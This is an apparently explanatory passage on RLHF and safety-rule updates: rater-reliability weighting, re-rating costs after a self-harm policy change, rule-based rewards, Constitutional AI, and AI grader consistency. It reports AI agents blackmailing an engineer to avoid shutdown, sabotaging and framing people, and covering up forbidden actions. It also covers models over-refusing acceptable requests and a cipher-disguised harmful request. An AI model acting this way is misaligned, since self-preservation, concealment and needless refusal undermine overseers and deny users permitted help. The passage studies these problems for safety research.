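RGPO, the method of Huang and colleagues, needs several ratings of each pair. It estimates how often each rater chooses A, B or a tie for each possible true verdict, which reveals raters who call too many ties. It then drops pairs whose most likely verdict is a tie and gives the rest more weight the more their raters agree. With equally reliable raters, a three-to-two vote counts about 58% as much as a unanimous one.

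The table compares ordinary DPO with DPO plus each method, using length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2. Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B are language models similar in size to Llama 3 8B.

| Method and training data | Language model | DPO | With weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-PO, UltraFeedback prompts | Mistral 7B | 28.5% | 35.5% |
| RE-PO, UltraFeedback prompts | Llama 3 8B | 40.8% | 44.1% |
| RE-PO, MultiPref | Mistral 7B | 28.8% | 31.8% |
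| RE-PO, MultiPref | Llama 3 8B | 36.7% | 41.1% |
| RGPO, MultiPref | Llama 3 8B | 35.6% | 38.3% |
| RGPO, MultiPref | Qwen2.5 7B | 50.8% | 52.0% |
| RGPO, HelpSteer2 | Llama 3 8B | 28.8% | 31.8% |
| RGPO, HelpSteer2 | Qwen2.5 7B | 44.3% | 46.4% |

The gains are consistent but mostly modest. The largest, seven points, came from data that does not identify raters, so RE-PO treated all the labels as one person's. That gain fell to less than three points when the reliability estimate started at 0.75 or 0.99 instead of 0.9. On HelpSteer2, the Qwen model scored 49.1% before any of this training, so RGPO only made the decline smaller. When the training data came from MultiPref, RGPO slightly lowered Qwen's score on Arena-Hard, a test with harder prompts.

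Both methods assume that each pair has one true preference. Huang and colleagues describe it as a statistical summary rather than the only correct answer, but the calculation still treats disagreement with it as error. This can be worse for honest minorities than being outvoted. In the ibuprofen example, a model might give the direct answer a 70% chance of being better, while a careful rater always prefers the referral to a pharmacist. If this rater judges only similar questions and the model stays the same, repeating RE-PO's two steps in full gives the rater's labels weights of 0.79, 0.62 and then 0.41. The third weight is below 0.5, so each vote for the referral now counts more against it than for it. Meanwhile, the majority's estimated reliability rises, so a 70-to-30 split moves towards apparent unanimity.

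A rater who agrees with the model on most other questions would keep a higher reliability, so people whose views differ across many subjects would be hurt most. Cao and colleagues found a persistent group of low-reliability raters among MultiPref's 227 raters and described them as noisy, but did not test whether they were careless or held different views. Huang and colleagues analyzed the same dataset and found that most of the lowest-scoring raters had rated too few pairs for a stable estimate.

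RGPO tends to drop evenly divided pairs, so it is less likely to reverse a minority's votes on them. It treated 29% of pairs in MultiPref and 32% in HelpSteer2 as ties, compared with 12% in each under ordinary voting. But dropping them removes evidence about contested requests, where a developer most needs to decide what the model should do. AlpacaEval 2 cannot detect this loss, because its average win rate doesn't measure how well the model serves people in the minority.

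Hidden test pairs with obvious right answers could help separate careless raters from honest dissenters, who should do as well on them as anyone else. A developer could base reliability weights on these pairs alone and leave disagreements about values for people to settle.

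## Why a changed safety rule needs a new round of ratings

When a developer changes its safety rules, the reward model still reflects judgements raters made under the old rules. OpenAI acknowledged in *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards* that the feedback it has already collected may then be out of date, and that it may need to collect new data.

### Which scores reverse

Suppose a rule tells the model to decline any conversation about self-harm, and the developer changes it to supportive engagement. The model should now acknowledge the person's distress, encourage them to seek help and keep talking, but it must still never help them to harm themselves. A user writes that they have been very low and want to die. Raters have four answers to rank:

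| Answer | Rank under the old rule | Rank under the new rule |
|---|---|---|
| A: "I can't answer that" | 1 | 3 |
| B: a sympathetic sentence, then a refusal to continue | 2 | 2 |
| C: a supportive reply that asks whether the user is safe and keeps talking | 3 | 1 |
| D: a reply that encourages self-harm | 4 | 4 |

Of the six comparisons, the three among A, B and C reverse, and the three against D stay correct. If the user had asked for a method of self-harm, the model should still withhold it, so fewer comparisons might reverse. The developer therefore can't flip every label on the topic. Each record shows only which answer won, so a person or an AI grader has to reread the answers.

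Adding new comparisons to the old ones works poorly unless the new ones far outnumber the old. Suppose the old data contains 1,000 comparisons between a short refusal and a supportive reply, and raters preferred the refusal in 90% of them. Under the new rule, raters prefer the supportive reply 90% of the time.

| New comparisons | Supportive reply's share of all wins | Its lead in score | How often the trained model gives it at β = 0.2 |
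|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | −2.20 | under 0.01% |
| 500 | 37% | −0.55 | 6% |
| 1,000 | 50% | 0 | 50% |
| 3,000 | 70% | 0.85 | 98.6% |
| 1,000, with the old ones removed | 90% | 2.20 | over 99.9% |

The last column assumes that the reference model gives the two replies equally often. Removing the old comparisons takes much less work than adding enough new ones to outweigh them, but until raters supply new ones, the reward model has no direct training data on self-harm. It would score answers about self-harm by their similarity to other answers, perhaps ones about weapons, where refusing is still right.

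Mu and colleagues at OpenAI trained one model on outdated safety ratings. It refused many requests it should have answered. When it should have refused, none of its replies had the style the current rules required, compared with 93.8% for a model trained on current ratings. A model trained without safety ratings also scored zero on style, so the outdated ratings didn't improve style. The older data may have differed in other ways too, so the rule change may not explain the whole gap.

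Re-ranking old answers may not be enough. If raters collected only refusals under the old rule, re-ranking them would show which refusal is best, but not that a supportive reply is better. Anthropic's 2022 paper *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a similar problem. The researchers wanted a model that would explain why a request was harmful and perhaps talk the user out of it, which they called "hostage negotiation". Their existing comparisons mostly taught the model what to avoid, so they planned to collect new ones.

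The developer also has to rewrite the example answers for supervised fine-tuning, because reinforcement learning can reward only answers the model writes. If the fine-tuned model gives a supportive reply 1% of the time, a group of 64 answers to one prompt has only a 47% chance of containing at least one.

### The update cycle

In *Introducing the Model Spec*, OpenAI set out its plan to have raters work from its *Model Spec* (2024), a public document on how its models should behave. A change to such a document affects the trained model only after several further steps:

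1. The developer rewrites the rating instructions, often with new examples.
2. Raters learn the new rule. OpenAI's safety raters had worked under similar instructions for several months, and a new rule can turn some of that practice into a bad habit.
3. Raters collect and judge new answers.
4. Researchers audit a sample. OpenAI did this weekly, looking for gaps in the instructions and sending raters corrections.
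5. The developer repeats supervised fine-tuning with the new examples and refits the reward model.
6. The language model goes through reinforcement learning again.
7. Researchers evaluate the result, both on requests that the new rule affects and on similar ones that it should leave alone.

A new task can also cause new mistakes. Anthropic's researchers usually had crowdworkers provoke harmful answers and choose the more harmful one. When the researchers asked them to choose the less harmful one instead, some workers found this confusing, since they were still trying to provoke harmful answers, and recorded the wrong choice. OpenAI had to keep clarifying its instruction to collect "diverse" answers, with concrete examples, throughout the project. Correcting the instructions does not fix ratings already submitted, so the developer may have to discard or recollect them.

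Audits of individual ratings can miss a fault in the overall balance of the data, as with the over-refusal at OpenAI. Mu and colleagues write that developers often discover such problems only after reinforcement learning. By then, they have completed six of the seven steps and may have to return to the first.

Some faults appear only when the public uses the model. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of the model behind Meta's AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. A reward model fitted to ratings of users' conversations scored version 12's answers above its predecessor's 70.7% of the time. But in a seven-day test, the people who used version 12 engaged with it 2.9% less. It had also started using far too many emojis. Meta changed the rating guidelines and the mix of data for the next three versions. Although the goal was engagement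 rather than safety, a safety fault could go unnoticed for the same reason.

Even checking whether the new reward model is better can require extra ratings. In one experiment, Nie and colleagues had three people judge each comparison. After training, measured accuracy rose only from 59.0% to 60.2% on a test set that used one randomly chosen verdict per comparison, but from 66.8% to 71.0% on comparisons where all three people agreed. A developer with one rating per test item could easily have concluded that the new data had barely helped.

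The rules may change again before the cycle is complete. Lilian Weng, then OpenAI's head of safety systems, told VentureBeat in 2024 that her teams spent a lot of time discussing the nuances of the safety rules, and that "by the end, the policy may have already evolved".

### Time and cost

Lambert describes a typical smaller contract for human comparisons, which costs about $500,000 and delivers weekly batches over six weeks. The first weeks go largely to calibration, and the buyer discards much of the early data. The buyer hopes the data will be visibly improving the model by the fourth or fifth week, but this doesn't always happen. An inexperienced team may spend the last weeks collecting ratings of a model it doesn't trust.

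The six weeks begin only after the developer and supplier sign a contract and agree on instructions. Suppliers schedule their raters weeks or months ahead, so a developer changing a rule can't always postpone a collection until the new wording is ready. New customers may also wait behind larger ones. Lambert thinks developers have probably spent millions of dollars on data that was never used in a final model.

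The rating itself is easier to cost. Mu and colleagues used about 6,700 safety prompts with four answers each. If a rater needs three minutes per answer, rating everything again takes

6,700 × 4 × 3 minutes = 80,400 minutes = 1,340 hours

before any audits. Twenty raters working 30 hours a week would need just over two weeks. At an assumed $40 an hour, their pay would come to about $54,000, and three ratings per answer would triple both figures.

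A narrow rule change needs much less re-rating. Only 604 of OpenAI's prompts called for a sympathetic refusal, the category for users who want to harm themselves or ask how to. Re-rating four answers to each would take about 121 hours, or roughly one long day for the same 20 people. The developer would first have to find those prompts. OpenAI also sorted its prompts automatically, but judging by the published agreement figures, the automatic sort missed about a tenth of the prompts that people had placed in this category. The developer would also need to check nearby requests, such as a story in which a character dies by suicide, to make sure the new ratings don't change how the model handles them.

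For a change of this size, rating is therefore a small part of the delay. Agreeing on the wording, training the raters, repeating the model's training and evaluating the result probably take about as long for 604 prompts as for 6,700.

Teams that already have raters and software can repeat the cycle quickly. In 2022, Anthropic retrained its reward models and language models roughly once a week for about five weeks, using 22,000 new comparisons. However, all of these comparisons concerned helpfulness, and the researchers were not introducing a new safety rule. For *Llama 2* (2023), Meta collected over 1.4 million comparisons in weekly batches and used them to train five successive RLHF versions of the model. Lambert counts 14 batches, which would average about 100,000 comparisons each.

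### Why ratings age even when the rules stay the same

Each round of training changes how the language model writes, so the reward model has to score answers unlike the ones raters saw. *Llama 2* warns that the reward model's accuracy "can quickly degrade" when this happens. Meta therefore collected new comparisons of the latest model's answers before each round. It did the same over six rounds for Llama 3, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024).

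Nie and colleagues measured how quickly this happens. They trained four reward models, each on all the comparisons available by a certain date, and tested them on four batches. The table shows accuracy on comparisons from existing conversations:

| Latest training data | September 2024 batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September | 72.5% | 57.2% | 55.8% | 57.5% |
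| October | 71.5% | 72.1% | 55.7% | 55.5% |
| November | 73.2% | 74.3% | 72.5% | 61.9% |
| December | 74.2% | 73.5% | 75.4% | 74.2% |

The September reward model's accuracy fell by about 15 points on a batch dated less than four weeks later. When raters themselves chatted with the characters, its accuracy on later batches was 50 to 51%, no better than guessing. Meta had deliberately kept its rating guidelines almost unchanged, so new rules can't explain much of the drop. The model's new way of writing may explain only part of it, because users may also have raised different topics.

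Other evidence suggests more directly that it matters which model wrote the rated answers. *Investigating on RLHF methodology* (2024) describes a reward model trained on answers from several well-known language models, including GPT-4 and Llama. The reward model matched human choices only 56% of the time on answers from the model the developers wanted to train. Anthropic compared two training runs that used the same number of comparisons. One used only answers from its earliest model, while the other also included answers from later, improved models. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the model trained on the mixed set.

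Better answers are also harder to tell apart. Anthropic's final reward model matched raters' choices on 74% of comparisons of answers from the earliest model, but only 67% of those from the latest. *RLHF Deciphered* calls repeated rounds of feedback effective but "naturally expensive and time-consuming".

When a safety rule changes, some of the old comparisons become wrong. Nie and colleagues credit their consistent guidelines for letting them combine batches from different months without conflict. If the rule stays the same, an old comparison between two weak answers is usually still correct, so developers have reason to keep it. For Llama 3, Meta trained each new reward model on all its comparisons, old and new, but used only the latest batches for DPO. Discarding old material can also do harm. The third RLHF version of Llama 2, which Meta trained only on answers from the second, got worse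 at writing rhyming poems. Meta fixed this by adding the best answers from all earlier versions.

Written example answers stay useful longer than ratings because, as Lambert points out, supervised fine-tuning doesn't depend on answers from the current model. An expert's example of a supportive reply can be used until the rule changes again.

Rating also takes longer when a model works as an agent, carrying out a task over many steps. A harmful step could be anywhere in the record and may not appear in the final message. If checking one attempt takes 30 minutes instead of three, rating four attempts at each of 6,700 tasks takes 13,400 hours. Hurrying the raters would save time but cause more mistakes.

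### Small changes and quick fixes

Some changes need few new ratings. Meta's AI characters often replied in English to people who wrote in Hindi. The developers added training examples based on these failures, along with extra comparisons to correct the reward model's preference for English. On a difficult test set, the failure rate fell from 75% to 1.5%. The rule was simple, and anyone could see whether an answer followed it.

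Safety rules can be harder to teach with a few examples. Mu and colleagues trained a model on only 518 answers from their human safety data. It was about four percentage points worse than a model trained on the full set, both at avoiding prohibited content and at answering acceptable requests. But when it should have refused, only 1.2% of its replies had the required style, compared with 93.8% for the model trained on the full set. Training on the small set had most of the full set's effect on whether the model refused, including a strong tendency to over-refuse, but almost none of its effect on how the model refused. A change from curt refusals to supportive conversation mostly concerns how the model replies, so a few examples may not be enough to teach it.

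Meta also used DPO as a "small patch" for urgent safety and style problems, which avoids waiting for a new reward model. But Meta's models went through reinforcement learning after DPO, and a reward model trained on ratings made under the old rule could undo the patch.

A developer can act within minutes by changing the system prompt, the instructions that a model receives before the user's first message. The 2024 *Model Spec* gives OpenAI's own system prompts priority over instructions from users and other companies. But the model may not follow them reliably. When people mildly challenged Meta's characters, an early version broke its written instructions in 26.6% of cases and a later one in 5.8%. Nie and colleagues attribute the improvement to their raters, who marked violations and rewrote poor answers, so how well the model followed its system prompt depended on earlier human work.

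Filters can also take effect quickly. Meta's system automatically rejects unsafe prompts and answers, which works well when a rule becomes stricter. But a filter can't make the model more helpful. Under the new self-harm rule, it could block a curt refusal but couldn't write the supportive reply that should replace it.

A developer can send a conversation to a different model instead of blocking it. OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) describes a router that passes conversations showing acute distress to its reasoning models. This helps only if those models already behave as the new rule requires. The router also has to recognise a rare event, since OpenAI estimates that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts. A detector that caught 90% of these and wrongly flagged 1% of the others would find 450 real cases and raise about 10,000 false alarms in a million messages.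 That many false alarms may be acceptable if each one only changes which model replies, but not if it ends the conversation.

Developers can also return to an earlier model, as OpenAI did after a GPT-4o update made the model flatter users, according to Information Age. This works when the earlier model followed the rule better, but if the rule is new, there may be no such model.

### How OpenAI changed its self-harm rules

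OpenAI's rules on self-harm have changed much like the rule in the example. Fortune (2023) reported on ChatGPT guidelines dated July 2022, which OpenAI updated that December. According to *OpenAI Removed Safeguards Before Teen's Suicide, Amended Lawsuit Claims* (Ostrovsky, 2025), the July version required the chatbot to refuse conversations about self-harm with a reply such as "I can't answer that". The *Model Spec* of 8 May 2024 instead instructed it to let users feel heard, encourage them to seek support, and "not change or quit the conversation". It still prohibited encouraging or enabling self-harm.

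The details of such rules can also decide a comparison. The *Model Spec* calls for crisis resources, ideally ones that suit the user's location. In Mu and colleagues' simplified example rules from the same year, an ideal reply to someone considering self-harm lists no resources. A rater comparing two supportive replies, one with a local crisis line and one without, would have to choose the first under the *Model Spec* and the second under the example rules.

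OpenAI revised the document again on 12 February 2025. The family of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide that April, is suing the company. According to a press report in the AI Incident Database, their complaint alleges that the two revisions moved self-harm from the topics ChatGPT should refuse to a list of "risky situations" requiring care. The family blames these changes for ChatGPT's conduct towards their son. OpenAI did not respond to Ostrovsky's request for comment.

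The dates of the documents don't show when the model's training changed. In May 2024, OpenAI wrote that it had not yet used the *Model Spec* in its current form, although parts came from its existing RLHF instructions. A new edition also doesn't necessarily change every rule. In February 2025, OpenAI wrote that some harmful requests required refusal or "extra caution". The 11 April edition kept this wording, but the 27 October edition replaced "extra caution" with "safe completion". Raters would need to know whether the standard had changed or only its name.

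The best-documented update came with the October revision. In *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI says it asked its models to pay closer attention to indirect signs of suicide risk, among other changes. Over several months, more than 170 clinicians wrote ideal answers, rated responses or advised on the approach. Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed over 1,800 responses to serious mental health situations. In OpenAI's automated tests on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, the new GPT-5 followed the desired behaviour 91% of the time, up from 77% for the 15 August version.

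OpenAI chose the test conversations and wrote the standard, and it does not say how many new ratings it used in training. The work still shows why a rule of this kind is hard to change. Judging a reply to someone in crisis takes expertise, whereas almost anyone can check whether a model has refused, and even the clinicians agreed with one another only 71 to 77% of the time. During this work, OpenAI also used faster measures, including the router, wider access to crisis hotlines and reminders to take breaks.

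## Having AI graders apply written rules

An AI grader is a language model that judges answers against written rules in place of a human rater. When a safety rule changes, the developer edits the written rules and reruns the grader on the answers, without waiting for people to learn the new rule and redo their ratings. How much human work this saves depends on how specific the rules are and how training uses the grader's judgments.

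### Constitutional AI

In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Anthropic's researchers trained a chatbot to be less harmful without any human labels for harm. They wrote a short list of principles, which they called a constitution. A language model reads two answers to a prompt and picks the one that better fits a principle, for instance the less harmful one. Like a human rater's choice, this gives a winner and a loser, so the developer can fit a reward model to many such choices and then run reinforcement learning as before. People still judged helpfulness, so the method replaced only part of RLHF.

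The researchers wanted to avoid collecting new human labels every time the objective changed. They also wanted to make the principles visible and to get rid of the evasive replies that Anthropic's earlier harmlessness training had encouraged.

Mu and colleagues object that a principle such as "choose the response that is less harmful" leaves the model to decide what counts as harm. The three raters who gave the crime fiction answer 7, 4 and 1 had the same freedom. A single AI grader would probably apply one reading of the rule, making the comparisons more uniform, but the developer did not choose that reading and may not know what it is.

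Constitutional AI also keeps the reward model, so whether people or an AI grader judge the answers, an unbalanced set can still cause over-refusal, as it did at OpenAI.

### How rule-based rewards work

OpenAI's rule-based rewards, which Mu and colleagues tested in 2024, use much more specific rules. The grader's verdicts also go directly into the reward during reinforcement learning, instead of first being used to train a reward model.

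1. Researchers break the safety rules into propositions, which are yes-or-no statements about an answer, such as that it contains a short apology, refuses the request or criticises the user.
2. They mark each proposition as desirable or undesirable for each kind of request. Refusing is right for a request for malware and wrong for a request to classify a hateful text.
3. The grader reads the prompt, the answer and instructions for judging one proposition, with a few examples. It may reply only "yes" or "no", and its probability of replying "yes" becomes a number between 0 and 1.
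4. The training program multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results.
5. It adds this sum to the score from a reward model trained only on helpfulness.

The formula is

total reward = reward model's score + w₁ × P(proposition 1) + w₂ × P(proposition 2) + …

Mu and colleagues split up the rules because they found that language models answer one narrow question more accurately than they apply a long set of rules.

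Suppose a user asks for malware. The numbers below are invented, and the example uses only three propositions:

| Answer | Reward model's score | Refuses (weight 1) | Criticises the user (weight −1) | Prohibited content (weight −3) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polite refusal | 0.00 | 0.98 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.90 |
| Scolding refusal | 0.10 | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.14 |
| Working malware | 1.50 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.95 | −1.34 |

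The reward model alone would favour the malware, since it has learned only to value helpfulness. The grader's verdicts put the polite refusal first.

To choose the weights, the developer needs sets of answers in a known order. A language model writes these to specification. For a request that the model should refuse, it writes one ideal refusal, two refusals with faults and one answer with prohibited content. The rules already determine the order, so nobody has to rate them. The loss for each pair is

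loss = max(0, 1 + worse answer's total − better answer's total)

which is zero once the better answer leads by at least 1. In the table, the polite refusal leads the scolding one by only 0.76, so the loss is 0.24, and a heavier penalty for criticising the user would reduce it.

The real system used between 18 and 23 weights for each category of request, including five for overall grades such as "ideal". With so few weights, a laptop can fit them in a couple of minutes, and about 300 prompts per category were enough.

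### The 518 answers labelled by hand

The researchers still had to check whether the grader applied the propositions correctly. They labelled 518 answers by hand and reworded the grader's instructions until its judgements matched theirs well. That is about 2% of the roughly 26,800 answers in OpenAI's human safety data. But each answer had 13 to 18 relevant propositions, so labelling them took around 7,600 yes-or-no judgements.

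Larger graders were much more accurate. On these answers, the smallest grader was right about 44% of the time, which is worse than chance. The next two sizes reached 68% and 75%, and the largest, comparable in size to GPT-4, reached 94%. Language models trained with larger graders also refused fewer acceptable requests.

Even a grader that judges 94% of propositions correctly would get all five propositions about an answer right only about 72% of the time, if its errors were independent. Adding up probabilities limits the effect of these errors, because one wrong verdict shifts the total but doesn't necessarily change which answer ranks first.

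### What the rules gained and gave up

In a human evaluation, researchers on the project judged answers from three models without knowing which model had written each one:

| Training | Answers without prohibited content | Acceptable requests not refused | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| Helpfulness and human safety ratings | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
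| Helpfulness ratings and rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

The rule-based model refused far fewer acceptable requests than the model trained on human safety ratings, and in exchange let some prohibited content through.

The rule-based model has the higher combined score, called F1, because F1 gives both kinds of failure equal weight, which a developer may not do. If the two percentages applied to equal numbers of answers, a developer who thinks one prohibited answer is worse than about 4.5 wrongful refusals would do better with the model trained on human ratings. But in ordinary use, acceptable requests are far more common than dangerous ones, so the wrongful refusals would add up much faster.

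The test was also fairly small, with 283 acceptable requests and 70 that the model should refuse. The safety gap was wider on 790 unsafe requests from real users, where OpenAI's automatic check found prohibited content in about 4% of the rule-based model's answers and 0.2% of those from the model trained on human ratings. That check used the same propositions as the rule-based training, but two other automatic tools also found several times as much prohibited content in the rule-based model's answers as in the other model's.

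Some of the unsafe answers may come from mislabeled requests. OpenAI automatically labeled each training prompt to decide which rules applied to it, and people agreed with only 85% of the "comply" labels. If a dangerous request gets that label, the grader rewards the model for answering it.

Changing the weights in a rule-based reward can change this balance. When Mu and colleagues set large weights by hand instead of fitting them, the trained model was about as safe as the one trained on human ratings but refused far fewer acceptable requests.

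### Correcting outdated ratings

The experiment most relevant to a developer whose rules have changed used the reward model trained on outdated safety ratings. Mu and colleagues added the rule-based reward to its scores without retraining it. The model trained on the combined scores was safer, its over-refusals fell by about ten percentage points, and the share of its refusals in the required style rose from zero to 75%. Adding the rule-based reward to the scores of the reward model trained on current human safety ratings reduced over-refusals by 16 points.

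To update the self-harm rule from the previous section so that the model engages supportively instead of refusing, the developer would mark refusal as undesirable for that category and add propositions such as "asks whether the user is safe". Researchers would then label some answers to check that the grader judges the new propositions correctly, and refit the weights. This would avoid most of the relabelling, but the developer would still have to retrain the language model with reinforcement learning and evaluate it again.

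Yes-or-no rules work less well for qualities that are hard to define. A grader can easily check whether a reply asks if the user is safe, but it is harder to judge whether the reply would make a desperate person feel heard. Mu and colleagues suggest combining rules with human ratings. For an essay, rules could ban slang while human ratings cover coherence.

### Training on the text of the rules

Constitutional AI and rule-based rewards use written rules to score answers. The language model in training never reads those rules and has to infer them from the scores. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a way to train on the text itself, for models that write out their reasoning before answering:

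1. Train a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
2. Put the relevant safety rules in its system prompt and have it answer safety-related requests, so that its reasoning refers to the rules.
3. Remove the rules from the prompts and use the remaining reasoning and answers for supervised fine-tuning. The model learns to recall rules that are no longer in front of it.
4. Continue with reinforcement learning, using a reward model that does have access to the rules.

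People write the rules, but nobody has to write or label the reasoning or the answers.

In OpenAI's example, a user encoded a request in a simple cipher and told the model not to print the decoded text. The user wanted to know how to take payments for a porn site without being traced by the police. OpenAI's o1 model decoded the request in its reasoning, worked through the rule against helping people break the law, and refused.

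OpenAI reports that o1 did better than GPT-4o and other leading models of the time at refusing disguised harmful requests and at answering harmless ones that only sound dangerous. It also handled kinds of safety problems that were not in its training. But o1 also reasoned better than GPT-4o in general, so these comparisons don't show how much of the improvement came from learning the rules.

A rule change still requires retraining, because the model was trained on the old text. But the developer can generate the new examples automatically, without first teaching raters the new rule.

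### Teaching the reasons

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested whether explaining a rule works better than showing a model obeying it. Anthropic had found that Claude 4 models, working as agents in fictional scenarios, sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Most of Anthropic's safety training then consisted of RLHF data from ordinary chats, with no examples of tool use. That had been enough for chatbots but not for models acting on their own.

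The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4 different kinds of extra training and measured how often it chose blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime:

| Extra training | Amount of text | Rate of misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Examples of an AI resisting similar temptations | about 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar examples, with the AI explaining its values | about 30 million tokens | about 3% |
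| More of these examples with explanations | about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing ethical dilemmas of their own | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

An AI judge selected the examples in the second row. The AI behaved well in all of them, yet training on them had little effect. When the researchers selected examples with the reward model from Anthropic's RLHF instead, the result was even worse. They think the reward model was poorly calibrated on how an agent should behave in such situations.

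The advice in the last row worked even though it hardly resembled the test. The person asking faced the dilemma, and the AI only advised. Claude wrote the advice, then rewrote each answer using the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution. Without that rewriting, the misconduct rate was 19%.

In another experiment, the researchers trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs behaving well, and the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. The benefit of such documents also lasted through later reinforcement learning. But Kutasov and colleagues write that these methods do not replace good reinforcement learning, and that their tests cover only a limited set of situations.

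Training directly on scenarios like the test was less reliable. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained this way and almost never resorted to blackmail, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training.

Seven months later, Lindsey (2026), another Anthropic researcher, was less hopeful. He wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. By then, Claude and other AI systems had attacked real people and computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions.

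The two accounts are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues also found that most of their obvious approaches generalised badly, and the ones that worked did so on a few tests of older models. Their results are good evidence that explanations teach more than bare examples do, but much weaker evidence that a model trained this way will follow its rules in situations nobody thought to test.

### People and AI graders in 2026

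Anthropic says *Claude's Constitution* plays "a crucial role" in training. The document is about 20,000 words long, and Anthropic uses it in both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, according to *Scaling Laws*, a podcast from the legal publication Lawfare (Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell, 2026). Anthropic also uses human reviewers.

OpenAI has likewise used both AI graders and people, including Project Lily's contractors and the clinicians who judged replies about mental health. Neither company publishes how much of the final reward comes from people rather than AI graders.

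Anthropic has also moved from a constitution that concentrated on explicit principles to one that concentrates on judging each situation, as Axios reported in *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (2026). Mu and colleagues instead broke rules into narrow questions that a grader could answer yes or no. Such questions are easier to check, but they cover only what their writers foresaw. A document that asks for judgement applies to more cases and gives the grader more room to interpret it.

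### Are AI graders more consistent than people?

An AI grader usually gives the same verdict when it grades the same work twice. In *Unfinished-Bench* (2026), a study of how AI agents come to break workplace rules, Claude Sonnet 5.5 labelled 21 records of agents' work twice. The two sets of labels matched in 86% to 100% of cases, depending on the question. For labels of the agents' stated reasons, kappa, which measures agreement corrected for chance, was 0.84.

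Different graders agree less. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) studied what happens when an AI agent condenses its working history into a summary. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol judged whether each of 269 rules had survived in the summary. They agreed on 88.8%, but most rules had survived, so much of that agreement would be expected by chance, and kappa was only 0.68.

InstructGPT's raters agreed with one another about 73% of the time, with a kappa of roughly 0.45. AI graders look better, but their questions were easier. They checked whether a summary still contained a rule, which is close to a matter of fact, while the raters chose between two answers that might both be acceptable. AI models also disagree on vaguer questions, as He and colleagues found with rules adapted from Anthropic's principles.

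There is also no answer key for a document like OpenAI's *Model Spec*, so researchers have used agreement between graders as a substitute, as Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) point out in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*. In one study they cite, a 2025 stress test of model specifications by Zhang et al. (a different team from the one behind *Diverging Preferences*), AI graders disagreed over whether some answers complied with the rules. If capable graders reach opposite verdicts on the same answer under the same rule, the wording may be at fault, and choosing a single grader would only hide the problem.

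### One rule or 57

Liao and colleagues found that a grader can also give conflicting verdicts depending on how many rules it reads at once. Six AI graders each judged the same 500 conversations against 57 rules simplified from the *Model Spec*, with the rules given all together and one at a time. Breaking any one rule counts as breaking the set, so the two procedures should give the same result.

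When given two rules, the graders were inconsistent in roughly 10 to 30% of conversations. When given all 57, they were inconsistent in 40 to 80%. Depending on the grader, between 65% and 79% of the rules had significantly different violation rates in the two settings. The graders were almost always more lenient when given all 57 rules.

The researchers' project page describes several cases:

| Chatbot's answer | Grader | Verdict on the relevant rule alone | Verdict with all 57 rules |
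|---|---|---|---|
| Tells a parent to try melatonin for a 10-year-old for a few weeks | Claude Haiku 5.5 | Violates the rule against giving regulated advice | No violation |
| Agrees that a user's family would be better off if the user died | Olmo-3-32B | Violates the rule against encouraging self-harm | No violation |
| Tells a tipsy passenger to take the wheel from a drunker driver | GPT-OSS-120B | Violates the rule against encouraging illegal behaviour | No violation |

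Many of the largest shifts involved style rules, such as being warm or concise, where leniency does little harm. But all six graders were also less likely to find a violation of a safety-critical rule against pursuing goals the model wasn't given.

The graders' verdicts on the individual rules had changed. The graders were not simply adding up those verdicts wrongly, because when they had to judge every rule before judging the whole set, the overall verdict almost always matched the individual ones.

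A grader's more lenient verdict with the full set of rules is sometimes correct, however, because separate checks can raise false alarms. Suppose a grader wrongly flags a harmless answer 1% of the time when it checks a single rule. Over 57 separate checks, it will flag 44% of harmless answers at least once, compared with 2% over two checks. Some of the growth in inconsistency could therefore come from false alarms. A grader asked only whether an answer is warm may also fault answers that are perfectly polite. False alarms could hardly explain the verdict on the self-harm answer, though.

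### Repairing the graders

Telling AI graders to go through the rules one by one did not reliably make them more consistent. Liao and colleagues required graders to write a verdict on each rule before giving an overall one. Compared with a plain request for a verdict, this made three graders more consistent and two less consistent.

Training worked better. Liao and colleagues used GRPO to reward Gemma-4-31B, a Google model, when its verdict on the full set of rules matched what its separate verdicts implied. On new conversations, its inconsistency rate fell from 70.9% to 37.5%. Training changed 36.4% of its verdicts on the full set but only 3.7% of those on individual rules, and the model wrote more about each rule before deciding. This method relied on the assumption that the separate verdicts were the better guide. The researchers say that training in the opposite direction would be equally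 valid, so the model became more consistent but not necessarily more accurate.

The researchers also tried changing the rules instead of the grader. One AI model revised the rules to make them less ambiguous, while another searched for conversations where the revised rules still gave unclear results. The two best versions made the grader consistent on 17.8% and 21.4% of the test conversations where it had been inconsistent before, but newly inconsistent on 4%. Both versions had added rules about which rules took priority and when exemptions applied. Without these, the grader had apparently been setting its own priorities.

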